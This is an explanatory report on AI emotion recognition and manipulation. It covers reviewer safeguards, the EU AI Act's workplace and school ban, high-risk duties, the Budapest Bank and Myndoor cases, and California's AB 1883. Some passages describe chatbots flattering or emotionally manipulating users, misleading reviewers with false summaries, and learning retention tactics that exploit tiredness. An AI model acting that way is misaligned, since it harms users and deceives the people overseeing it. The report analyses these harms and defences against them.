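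Organisations can learn much of this without sensors. They can limit shifts, mix in cases with known answers, and watch for long runs of identical decisions. These checks measure the quality of the work directly, and a reviewer can dispute the result by looking at the same cases.

Flagging users whom a chatbot is manipulating is harder still, because manipulation can feel pleasant. The people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, so an emotion detector might have missed the problem. A detector could work better on companion apps that annoy people who are trying to leave, but a program could spot those cases by checking whether the chatbot ignored a goodbye. Checking the chatbot's replies also avoids collecting more data about the user's feelings.

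### Written review, several reviewers and no camera

The simplest safeguard is for the reviewer to judge a written record without talking to the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't exploit one person's weaknesses. This protection is lost when annotators chat with the model, as some did for the HH-RLHF collection, because their messages reveal something about them. Developers could have one person hold the conversation and another rate it later.

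Models can still persuade reviewers in writing. They have out-argued elite debaters in text alone, and a misleading summary can deceive a reviewer in any mood. So reviewers also need evidence from sources other than the model. In the booking example, users couldn't see that the booking had failed, but a reviewer could have found out from the booking system's records.

Using several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, a majority will approve only about 10% of the bad answers. If all three fall for the same flattering answers, the majority will still approve 20%. Reviewers with different backgrounds who don't see one another's decisions are more likely to err independently. They also cost more, so an organisation that needs thousands of decisions a day may use them only for its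 most serious decisions.

Withholding camera and voice input removes signals that few approval tasks require. A model that checks invoices, for example, doesn't need to hear the employee's voice. The restriction is easy to impose, and outsiders can verify it more easily than a promise not to use the data. But the model still receives text, and a typed remark about sadness was enough to make the warm models less accurate. Removing user profiles and old conversations eliminates another source of information, although this may make the model less helpful.

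None of these measures ensures that a tired person will stop a system in time. An organisation can make the decision to stop depend less on how anyone feels by setting conditions in advance. For instance, an agent could lose access to the bank account after any unauthorised payment, so that an employee would have to justify restarting it rather than find the resolve to stop it. Such rules work only for failures that someone has foreseen, so people still have to judge the rest.

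## The EU ban in workplaces and schools

Since 2 February 2025, European Union law has prohibited employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies no matter how accurate the system is.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

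The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did not include this ban in its draft of April 2021. That draft classed emotion recognition as high-risk (legal, but with extra duties) only when police or migration, asylum and border authorities used it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

Two months later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for much stricter rules in a joint opinion on the draft. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it everywhere, except for well-specified uses in health or research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

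In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in workplaces, education, policing and border control. After Parliament negotiated with the member states' governments, the ban that became law in 2024 covered only workplaces and education. It therefore does not cover lie detectors for travellers, such as iBorderCtrl.

### The wording of the ban

Article 5(1)(f) covers three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service for the prohibited purpose, and using it. The European Commission interprets these terms in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Placing on the market means supplying the system in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free, including through online access. Putting into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use a system built in-house. Use covers everything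 after that, including misuse the maker never intended.

The ban applies both to the provider that sells a system and to the deployer, meaning the employer or school that uses it. If a manager uploads an employee's photograph to a general-purpose chatbot and asks how she feels, a prohibition in the chatbot's terms doesn't make the employer's use legal. A vendor that moves its headquarters abroad, as MorphCast did, is still subject to the ban if it sells the prohibited system to employers in the EU. The Act exempts military and national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and purely personal use.

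The prohibited purpose is "to infer emotions of a natural person". Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The ban doesn't use that term or mention intentions or biometric data. Most disputes about the ban's scope come from these differences.

Two of the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before its articles, help clarify the ban. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it. Recital 18 lists examples of emotions, such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement. It excludes physical states, such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture, such as a frown or a raised voice.

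Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition has "limited reliability", lacks specificity and doesn't generalise well. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their review of facial expressions. The second reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

### Which inferences count

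The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to rely on them. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), for example, bases its summary of the ban, *Prohibited practices*, on the guidelines.

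The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which it defines broadly to include faces, voices, gestures, gait, eye movements, typing rhythm, heartbeats and brain activity, but not written words. The ban therefore covers software that infers annoyance from an employee's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the words she types.

If a worker smiles in a video meeting when his boss announces weekend shifts, the ban allows software to record the smile. One of the Commission's examples is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The ban applies if the software infers that the worker is happy or hiding anger. It doesn't stop the employer from running a sentiment classifier on what he types in the meeting chat, such as "no problem".

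Wolters Kluwer warns that vendors could exploit the exclusion for obvious expressions by presenting an emotion reader as a smile detector. The US privacy group EPIC raised the same concern in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), after the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on the ban. A vendor could also sell software that only counts smiles and leave the manager to conclude that an employee who seldom smiles is unhappy. The software would not have inferred any emotion, but the effect on the employee could be the same.

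Apart from these exclusions, the Commission wants a broad reading of "emotion". A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". The ban also covers software that infers boredom, interest or attention. Cameras like those in Hangzhou, which alerted the teacher when a student seemed inattentive, would almost certainly be illegal in an EU school.

### Who counts as a worker or a student

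The Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual space where people work, including shops, cars, building sites and video calls. The Dutch authority also includes people's homes when they work there, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people have the same protection as employees. So do job applicants and people on probation, although the article doesn't mention recruitment. The Commission reasons that applicants are also in a weak position and that the rest of the Act treats hiring as part of employment.

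The ban covers public and private education institutions at every level, from schools to vocational and continuing training, whether they teach in person or online. It also covers admissions tests. Teachers are protected as workers, so a school can't make a banned classroom system legal by using it on teachers instead of students.

The Commission allows some emotion recognition for practice. A call-centre agent may use it to train her voice, and a drama student may use it in a role-play, as long as the results can't affect how anyone assesses, promotes or certifies them. For the agent, this means the results must not reach the people who make personnel decisions. Kupiec points out in *Teaching without emotions* that permitted practice is harder to distinguish from banned use if an institution is likely to reuse the results for other purposes. A training tool that stores its scores on the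 employer's server would be an obvious risk.

### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions could fall under the medical exception, even though it analyzes the colleagues rather than the employee.

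The ban's exception for medical and safety uses does not cover a wellbeing programme that monitors everyone's stress. According to the Commission, it also does not cover a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in a school. This is a strict interpretation, since depression is an illness and detecting it sounds like a medical purpose. But employers who say they want to help are often also interested in productivity, as Wolters Kluwer notes, and an employee may not want her employer to know that she is depressed. The Commission says the ban does not apply to medical practitioners who use emotion recognition while examining patients.

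Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer may monitor stress or concentration if a lapse would be dangerous, for instance when an employee handles hazardous chemicals. Even then, the employer has to show that the monitoring is necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. The employer must also limit how long the monitoring lasts and whom it covers, and may not reuse the readings to judge the employee's performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion before monitoring begins.

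Member states may protect workers further. A country could, for example, prohibit emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Five cases

The table applies the ban, as the Commission interprets it, to five systems.

| System | Does the ban allow it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interview software that scores enthusiasm from face and voice | No | Job applicants count as workers |
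| Call-centre tool that reads customers' emotions but also hears staff | Yes, with safeguards for staff | Customers are not workers |
| Exam proctoring that tracks students' eyes | Yes, unless it also infers emotions | Where someone looks is not an emotion |
| Online language course that reads learners' emotions | Yes, unless an education institution requires it | An app is not normally an education institution |
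| Alarm that detects a pilot's fatigue | Yes | Fatigue is a physical state |

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) describes interview software that looks for enthusiasm, confidence, stress and disengagement in candidates' faces and voices. Enthusiasm isn't among the examples in Recital 18, but excitement is, and the list isn't exhaustive. The vendor could take its product outside the ban by analysing only the words. HireVue's current software, which turns a transcript into a score for competencies such as adaptability, appears to be outside it for that reason and because a competency isn't an emotion. (Other rules for recruitment software still apply.)

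Call centres are a harder case because calls carry the employee's voice as well as the customer's. The Commission accepts software that detects customers' anger, for example to help agents cope with it. It also considers systems outside the ban if they are aimed mainly at other people but inevitably pick up employees, such as stadium crowd monitors that also scan security staff. The deployer must still use safeguards and make sure that the staff aren't harmed as a result.

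A call-centre tool that analysed only the customer's audio would probably comply with the ban. If it also showed a supervisor that an agent sounded irritable, the employer would be violating it. Hungary's data protection authority dealt with a similar system in the Budapest Bank case of 2022, before the AI Act existed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority told the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately from customers', because employees are in a subordinate position.

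An employer might still rate agents by how angry their customers sound. This could put agents under as much pressure as having their own voices monitored, but the ban doesn't appear to cover it, because the software infers only the customers' emotions.

Exam software may track a student's gaze to check for forbidden notes, but it falls under the ban if it also reports that the student is anxious. Outputs between these two, such as "likely intent to glance off-screen", are harder to classify. Kupiec, who gives this example, would treat it as prohibited because the software attributes an aim to the student. A report that she looked away for 12 seconds is safer for the school and easier for her to challenge.

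The same language course app can be legal for someone who downloads it at home and illegal for a student whose university requires it. A commercial course that awards certificates is a less clear case, because the Commission considers certificates a key feature of education institutions but says that such institutions are normally officially accredited. If an employer required the course and received the emotion readings, the workplace part of the ban would probably apply instead.

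The pilot's alarm doesn't need the safety exception, because detecting fatigue isn't emotion recognition. But the equipment may be able to detect more than fatigue. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that detects tiredness and brief lapses into sleep from brain waves. If a software update let such a headband report anxiety too, the airline would need to justify that function under the safety exception.

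### Disputes about the scope

The hardest question is whether the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. For example, software might predict from an employee's face in video calls that she plans to resign. The legislators wrote "emotions or intentions" in Article 3(39) but only "emotions" in Article 5(1)(f), so a court could conclude that they deliberately left intentions out of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum leans towards this view and argues that the guidelines don't clarify the point. But the Commission states that the ban should include systems that identify or infer intentions, and the Dutch authority agrees. Neither the Act nor the guidelines defines an intention.

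The Commission applies the definition in Article 3(39) to the ban, arguing that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This widens the ban to intentions but limits it to biometric data. A court that followed only the wording of Article 5(1)(f) would exclude intentions and include non-biometric data. The ban would then cover inferring sadness from employees' emails but not predicting a resignation from someone's face. The Future of Privacy Forum's reading limits the ban to biometric data and also excludes intentions, which is harder to defend because it applies only half of the definition.

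"Biometric data" has two meanings in EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition leaves out this condition. The Commission therefore applies the AI Act's broader definition to the ban and the GDPR's definition to questions of data protection.

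The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this seems to ignore Recital 14 of the AI Act, under which the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. The outcome could matter a lot for sensors that measure stress but can't tell one person from another. An office chair that estimates nervousness from heart rate and breathing, for example, would be illegal under the broader definition but might be legal under the narrower one. Systems that analyse faces or voices would be less affected, since those signals can often identify people. The Commission has the better argument, because the legislators left the identification condition out of the article and a recital can't restore it.

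A smaller problem is whether the ban covers moods, which psychologists usually describe as longer-lasting than emotions and less tied to a particular event. The Act doesn't mention the distinction, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether software may detect an employee's mood. The Commission's broad reading already includes attitudes, which suggests that the ban covers moods too. Otherwise a vendor could avoid it by relabeling "sad" as "in a low mood".

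Stress has both physical and mental symptoms. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission counts it as an emotion, since the Commission explains that general stress monitoring doesn't qualify for the exceptions. It wouldn't need to explain this if it saw stress as a physical state like fatigue.

Many products infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also labels the speakers' moods. The Future of Privacy Forum regards their status as unclear, but the Commission's examples partly clarify it. Exam software meant mainly to catch cheating falls under the ban if the school also uses it to detect anxiety. The Commission is more lenient about stadium monitors, which are aimed at other people and only happen to pick up employees. A transcriber that labels employees' moods from their voices is aimed at the employees themselves, so an employer who switches that function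 on is probably breaking the ban.

It is less clear whether the vendor breaks the ban by selling the transcriber with the function. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that a vendor may break the ban if it places a system on the market that is merely able to infer emotions. Taken literally, this could affect many general-purpose products, since the ability to label emotions in a face is now common.

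### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* names Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission and France's data protection authority, CNIL. According to the software company Belitsoft's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, these authorities gained their full powers of investigation on 2 August 2026, and people have been able to file complaints with them since that date. The ban had already been law for 18 months by then.

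Some countries were still not ready in the summer of 2026. In Italy, the decree on the authorities' powers was still a draft on 29 July, when the country's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), gave its opinion on it.

An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect two days earlier and gave a larger role to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office alone supervises providers whose systems run on general-purpose models they developed themselves, with some exceptions, and providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. If an employer used ChatGPT to infer emotions from photographs of its staff, the national authority would deal with the employer, and the AI Office would handle any case against OpenAI.

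The same law added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans are due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The law did not change the ban on inferring emotions.

### The Myndoor case

No authority appears to have announced a fine under the ban yet. The closest thing to a test case concerns Myndoor, a small Italian company that sells a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Employers buy the plug-in, and employees decide whether to switch it on. It estimates their stress from the wording of their messages and gives them suggestions.

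The employer couldn't see any individual's results, but it could ask for a weekly report on the overall stress level if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. One company had received such a report. The Italian authority inspected Myndoor in June 2025, after press reports that public bodies were using the product.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) found no violation by Myndoor and imposed no fine. The one company that had received a report couldn't have worked out which employees it described. But the authority warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break the law, since another employer might be able to identify the people behind the figures. In a firm with ten employees, for example, a report on ten users would cover everyone. The authority told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning the results in any form, even indirectly.

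PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) presents this as a warning under both the GDPR and the AI Act, which overstates the AI Act's role. The formal warning is based only on the GDPR and Italian law, although the Garante cited Article 5(1)(f) in its reasoning and concluded that employers must not receive what such systems infer about their staff. The Garante didn't discuss whether chat messages are biometric data. Under the Commission's guidelines they aren't, so the ban wouldn't apply to Myndoor.

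In the podcast episode *AI Act loophole*, Bateman suggests that Myndoor got around the ban by offering its plug-in as an employee perk. The Garante did accept this arrangement, comparing it to an employer paying for health insurance or counselling without learning who uses it. But the plug-in reads only text, so the decision doesn't show that the same arrangement would be legal for software that reads faces or voices.

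Italian law is stricter than the AI Act on this point. A rule dating from the Workers' Statute of 1970 prohibits employers from collecting information that isn't relevant to a person's work, and breaking it can be a crime. The Garante treats employees' emotional state, including their stress, as such information. Italian employers are therefore not allowed to collect it from chat messages, even though the Commission leaves text outside the EU ban.

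## EU rules for uses that remain legal

A bank in the EU may analyse its customers' voices for anger, because the ban on emotion recognition protects workers and students but not customers. A concert organiser may scan an audience for aggression, and a company may sell a watch that tracks its wearer's mood. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and imposes duties on data, testing, documentation and human oversight. These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, the main limits are a duty to tell people about the system, data protection law and a ban on harmful manipulation.

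### Which systems are high-risk

Point 1(c) of the Act's Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if their providers intend them for emotion recognition (current wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rule covers inferences from biometric data, so it does not apply to software that analyses only written words.

The table shows the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The final version was due by the end of 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it by early December, so the details could still change.

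| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from their voices | Yes | It infers emotions, even if only for statistics |
| Watch that tracks the wearer's mood from voice and heart rate | Yes | It infers emotions, even if only the wearer sees them |
| Cameras that measure players' excitement or frustration to improve a video game | Yes | Facial expressions are a source of biometric data |
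| Cameras that look for aggressive moods in a concert audience | Yes | They analyse individuals to judge the crowd |
| Police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" | Yes | They infer anger from the body and face |
| Car system that detects a drowsy driver | No | Drowsiness is a physical state |
| Device that counts a newsreader's smiles | No | It doesn't infer an emotion from the smile |

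The five high-risk systems differ greatly in how much harm they could do. A wrong reading from the watch might produce an unhelpful suggestion, while one from a police camera could lead an officer to use force. They are in the same class because point 1(c) classifies systems by what they infer, regardless of who receives the output.

The Act lets providers claim an exemption for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. But systems can't be exempt if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour. Rating someone's mood would probably count as profiling. According to the European Commission, having a person check the output doesn't make a system exempt either.

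The Commission doesn't treat text-only companion chatbots as high-risk under the emotion recognition rule, but says that a companion chatbot might be high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The duties for high-risk systems could therefore apply to a chatbot that infers loneliness from a user's voice but not to one that infers it from typed messages.

The provider's intention may also be unclear. A voice companion could learn to speak gently to people who sound sad without ever producing the label "sad". The provider might argue that it intended to build a pleasant voice, not an emotion recognition system. The draft doesn't explain how regulators should decide such a case.

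Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose can become its legal provider and take on the provider's duties. This can happen when a business turns a general-purpose model into an emotion recognition system, for example by using it to rate customers' voices. The original developer must normally help by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A business that ignores such a restriction could be responsible for a model without having seen its training data.

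### What high-risk providers must do

Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, a provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable training and test data, document how the system works and make it keep logs. It must also give deployers instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't set a minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy level and the metric it used in the instructions.

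Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried out a similar assessment in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). They rebuilt the emotion recognition network from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. The network chooses between anger, fear, calm and surprise. They assessed it using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and improved it until it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They didn't assess the catalogue's other four areas, which include data protection and human control.

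The original network's answers matched the labels on 53.9% of images, compared with 25% for guessing. But its confidence was only about 27%, so it was giving the four emotions almost equal probabilities. The documentation gave only accuracy, and the researchers found the problem by testing the network themselves.

The improved network reached 68.2% accuracy, above the target of 60%. Some of the gain may come from the test images, because the researchers also changed the mix of datasets. Confidence should match accuracy, so they are only partly right to count its rise to 78.7% as an improvement in reliability. The original network was not confident enough, and the new one seems overconfident by about ten percentage points.

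Whether differences in accuracy between groups are acceptable also depends on what the system is for. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for Black people, and Autischer and colleagues considered these gaps acceptable. (Software had guessed each person's race, sex and age from the picture, so some people may be in the wrong group.) For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was only 45.6%. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people and didn't consider this age group the installation's main audience. They accept that the low accuracy would need fixing for other uses. A bank with many elderly customers, for instance, would need a system that worked better for them.

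### Accuracy without an agreed right answer

All these scores measure agreement with labels that describe how a face looks. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring a person's emotions, which most people would take to mean what the person feels. A provider could therefore truthfully report 68% accuracy without testing whether its system can tell what people feel.

The data requirements in Article 10 raise the same problem, because datasets must be as free of errors as possible given the system's purpose. If annotators label a dissatisfied customer's polite call "calm", the label is correct for a system that predicts how she sounds to others but wrong for one meant to detect dissatisfaction.

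The most useful accuracy statement would include the source of the correct answers (such as annotators or the customers themselves), the share of flags that were correct, and how common the emotion was in the test. The Act doesn't explicitly require these details, but its general wording is broad enough for regulators to ask for them.

A provider could instead promise only to detect who "sounds angry". This would be more honest, but the product would probably still be high-risk, since the European Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion here too.

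Human oversight has a similar limit. A supervisor who replays a call can only add another observer's opinion on whether the customer sounded angry, and would have to ask the customer to find out how she felt.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in setting up national authorities and writing technical standards.

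These standards would turn general requirements, such as appropriate accuracy, into specific tests. A system that meets an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

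The missing standards matter particularly for emotion recognition. Under Article 43, a provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied official standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The amending law includes a separate code for bodies qualified to assess emotion recognition. If the duties applied today, self-certification like that tried by Autischer and colleagues wouldn't be enough, even with good results.

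Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the provider significantly changes its design on or after that date. Otherwise, the provider can sell new copies of the same model without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. For example, a vendor that replaces an outdated face classifier with a better one could lose the exemption.

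Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030, when their providers and deployers must comply even if the design hasn't changed. A police force that bought emotion-reading body cameras in 2027 might use them for about three years before the high-risk rules applied. Other laws, including those on data protection and police powers, would still limit how it could use them.

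### The duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. The amending law left this duty unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Act's transparency duties kept this date, with one limited exception. Providers of some existing systems have more time to mark AI-generated content, which doesn't affect the duty for emotion recognition.

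The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Companies had less than two weeks to adapt to the guidance, although they had known about the duties since 2024.

Under the Act, the notice must be clear and reach people no later than their first exposure to the system. A bank could play a message before it starts analysing a call, and a concert organiser could put signs at the entrance. A sentence buried in a long privacy policy would probably not be enough. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

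The duty to give notice has two important gaps. Deployers don't have to give notice when the law permits them to use a system to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, provided there are suitable safeguards. This could exempt the police body cameras. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who wore emotion-reading glasses at a family dinner wouldn't have to tell the relatives whose faces the software analysed.

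Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people of the system's "operation", but it doesn't explicitly require them to disclose the reading, its accuracy or how they will use it, and it doesn't give people a right to refuse. Even people who understand the notice may gain little protection from it. In the virtual reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, telling participants about the sensors didn't clearly reduce how far the chatbot moved their opinions. Data protection law can require more information and a way to object.

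### The Budapest Bank decision

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. The best-known case in which it was used against emotion recognition involved Budapest Bank, which recorded all its customer service calls. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), software analysed the new recordings every night, looking for keywords and estimating each customer's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to decide which customers to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

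It also used them to rate the work of its call-centre staff, as CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports. Hungary's data protection authority opened an investigation in 2021. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, which required it to weigh its reasons for using the data against the effect on the people concerned. The authority found that the bank hadn't done this properly. It also held that organisations can't use legitimate interests as a last resort when they have no other legal basis, as Technology's Legal Edge reports.

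The bank's own risk assessment had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights. The main safeguards were supposed to be informing customers and letting them object, but customers received no specific information about the emotion analysis, and the system had no technical means of excluding customers who objected. The bank knew this when it planned the system. The authority also found that the bank had broken the GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose.

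On 8 February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and allowed the remaining processing to continue only if the bank made it comply with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) describes this as Hungary's largest data protection fine at the time. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld a fine of about the same size on a large Hungarian bank for emotion analysis in customer care. It doesn't name the bank, but the details match Budapest Bank.

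The authority didn't rule that all AI analysis of calls is illegal, but DLA Piper reports that it considered emotion analysis justified only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as the treatment of some patients. The authority also found that the software was poor at predicting customers' emotions, and a bank can hardly justify intruding on every caller's privacy with a tool that doesn't reliably find the dissatisfied ones.

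The bank could easily have tested the software, because its employees were already calling some customers back. They could have asked those customers whether they had been dissatisfied, and called a random sample of the others to see how many dissatisfied customers the software had missed. Good results would have strengthened the bank's case, but the bank would still have had to inform customers and let them object.

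The decision also shows that the GDPR can restrict emotion recognition without treating emotions as a special category of data, such as health data or biometric data used to identify someone. The authority did not find that the bank had broken Article 9, which sets stricter rules for those categories. It relied on ordinary requirements such as transparency and a valid legal basis. Software that infers emotions from identifiable people's emails or chats falls outside the AI Act's emotion recognition rules, but these GDPR requirements still apply to it because they don't depend on biometric data.

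### When manipulation is illegal

A customer who knows that a chatbot is reading her emotions can still be vulnerable to what it does next. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative techniques since 2 February 2025, whether they use text, faces or voices. Reading someone's emotions isn't enough to break this ban. A regulator would have to prove that:

- the chatbot used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
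- their aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people took a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken; and
- this caused significant harm to them or others, or was reasonably likely to.

Suppose a chatbot detects frustration in a customer who wants to cancel a subscription, and warns her about what she will lose. If the warning is false, the regulator can show deception. If it is true but the chatbot timed it for when she was too tired to argue, the regulator would have to show that the timing was purposefully manipulative.

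That could be difficult if the chatbot learned the tactic from records of who cancelled and nobody at the company chose it. The Act helps the regulator because it covers a technique's effect as well as its aim, and according to Recital 29, the company doesn't have to intend significant harm. But neither provision fully settles whose purpose counts when a model learns to manipulate by itself. The case would be stronger if the company had seen what the chatbot was doing and kept it running because the tactic increased revenue.

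An individual customer can seldom prove that she would have cancelled if the chatbot had behaved differently. The company's own experiments could provide better evidence. If 30% of customers cancelled after a neutral reply and 20% after a reply adapted to their emotions, about one customer in ten probably stayed because of the adaptation. The two groups of customers would have to be similar, and the replies could not differ in any other way. The EU's AI Office can demand access to the systems of companies it supervises and order those companies to keep their data.

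Showing that people changed their behaviour still wouldn't prove that the chatbot had impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Many of the people De Freitas and colleagues studied kept chatting with a companion chatbot after saying goodbye, but repeated that they wanted to leave. They may have understood their choice and stayed out of politeness.

Harm may be the biggest obstacle, because Recital 29 refers to sufficiently serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. An extra minute and a half of conversation is far too small an effect to qualify. A chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable user to take drugs, as one did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, would be a much clearer case. Months of emotional dependence on a companion chatbot might also qualify, but the regulator would need evidence that the chatbot's tactics had contributed to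 it.

It is less clear whether many small losses can add up to significant harm. An unwanted subscription might cost each customer only €10 a month but earn the company millions. Regulators could argue that the losses should be added together, because the Act mentions harm to a "group of persons".

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Temporary sadness or tiredness isn't listed, so the ban wouldn't normally cover targeting people in a bad mood. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate advertising practices aren't in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. A regulator dealing with an unwanted subscription might find it easier to use EU consumer law, which prohibits unfair commercial practices whether or not they involve AI.

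## California and other jurisdictions

From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit employers from using AI to infer how their employees feel. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026. It appears to cover emotions inferred from written messages, which the European Commission considers outside the EU ban. Unlike the EU ban, it doesn't protect students, and its safety exception is much vaguer. Elsewhere, emotion recognition mostly falls under general rules on biometrics, privacy or AI. China and some US states seem to have moved in the opposite direction by requiring chatbot companies to notice when users are in distress.

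### What AB 1883 prohibits

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states or to collect their neural data. Neural data are measurements of activity in the brain or in nerves elsewhere in the body.

The rule on neural data applies whatever the employer wants the data for. A headband that detects tiredness from brain waves can be legal in the EU, where tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, but would be illegal in California unless the safety exception applied. A wristband that measures sweating is harder to classify, because nerves control the sweat glands but the wristband measures only the skin.

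A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation. Cameras, microphones and time-tracking software count. The law doesn't prohibit a manager from watching a meeting and concluding that a worker is annoyed.

The definition of an employer is just as broad, covering anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even through an agent. It includes labour contractors and public bodies such as cities, school districts and the University of California.

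The law exempts some work on aircraft, space, defence and national security, but only if the work is done under a federal law, regulation or binding contract and the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply. For example, a defence company couldn't use the exemption to monitor the mood of its canteen staff.

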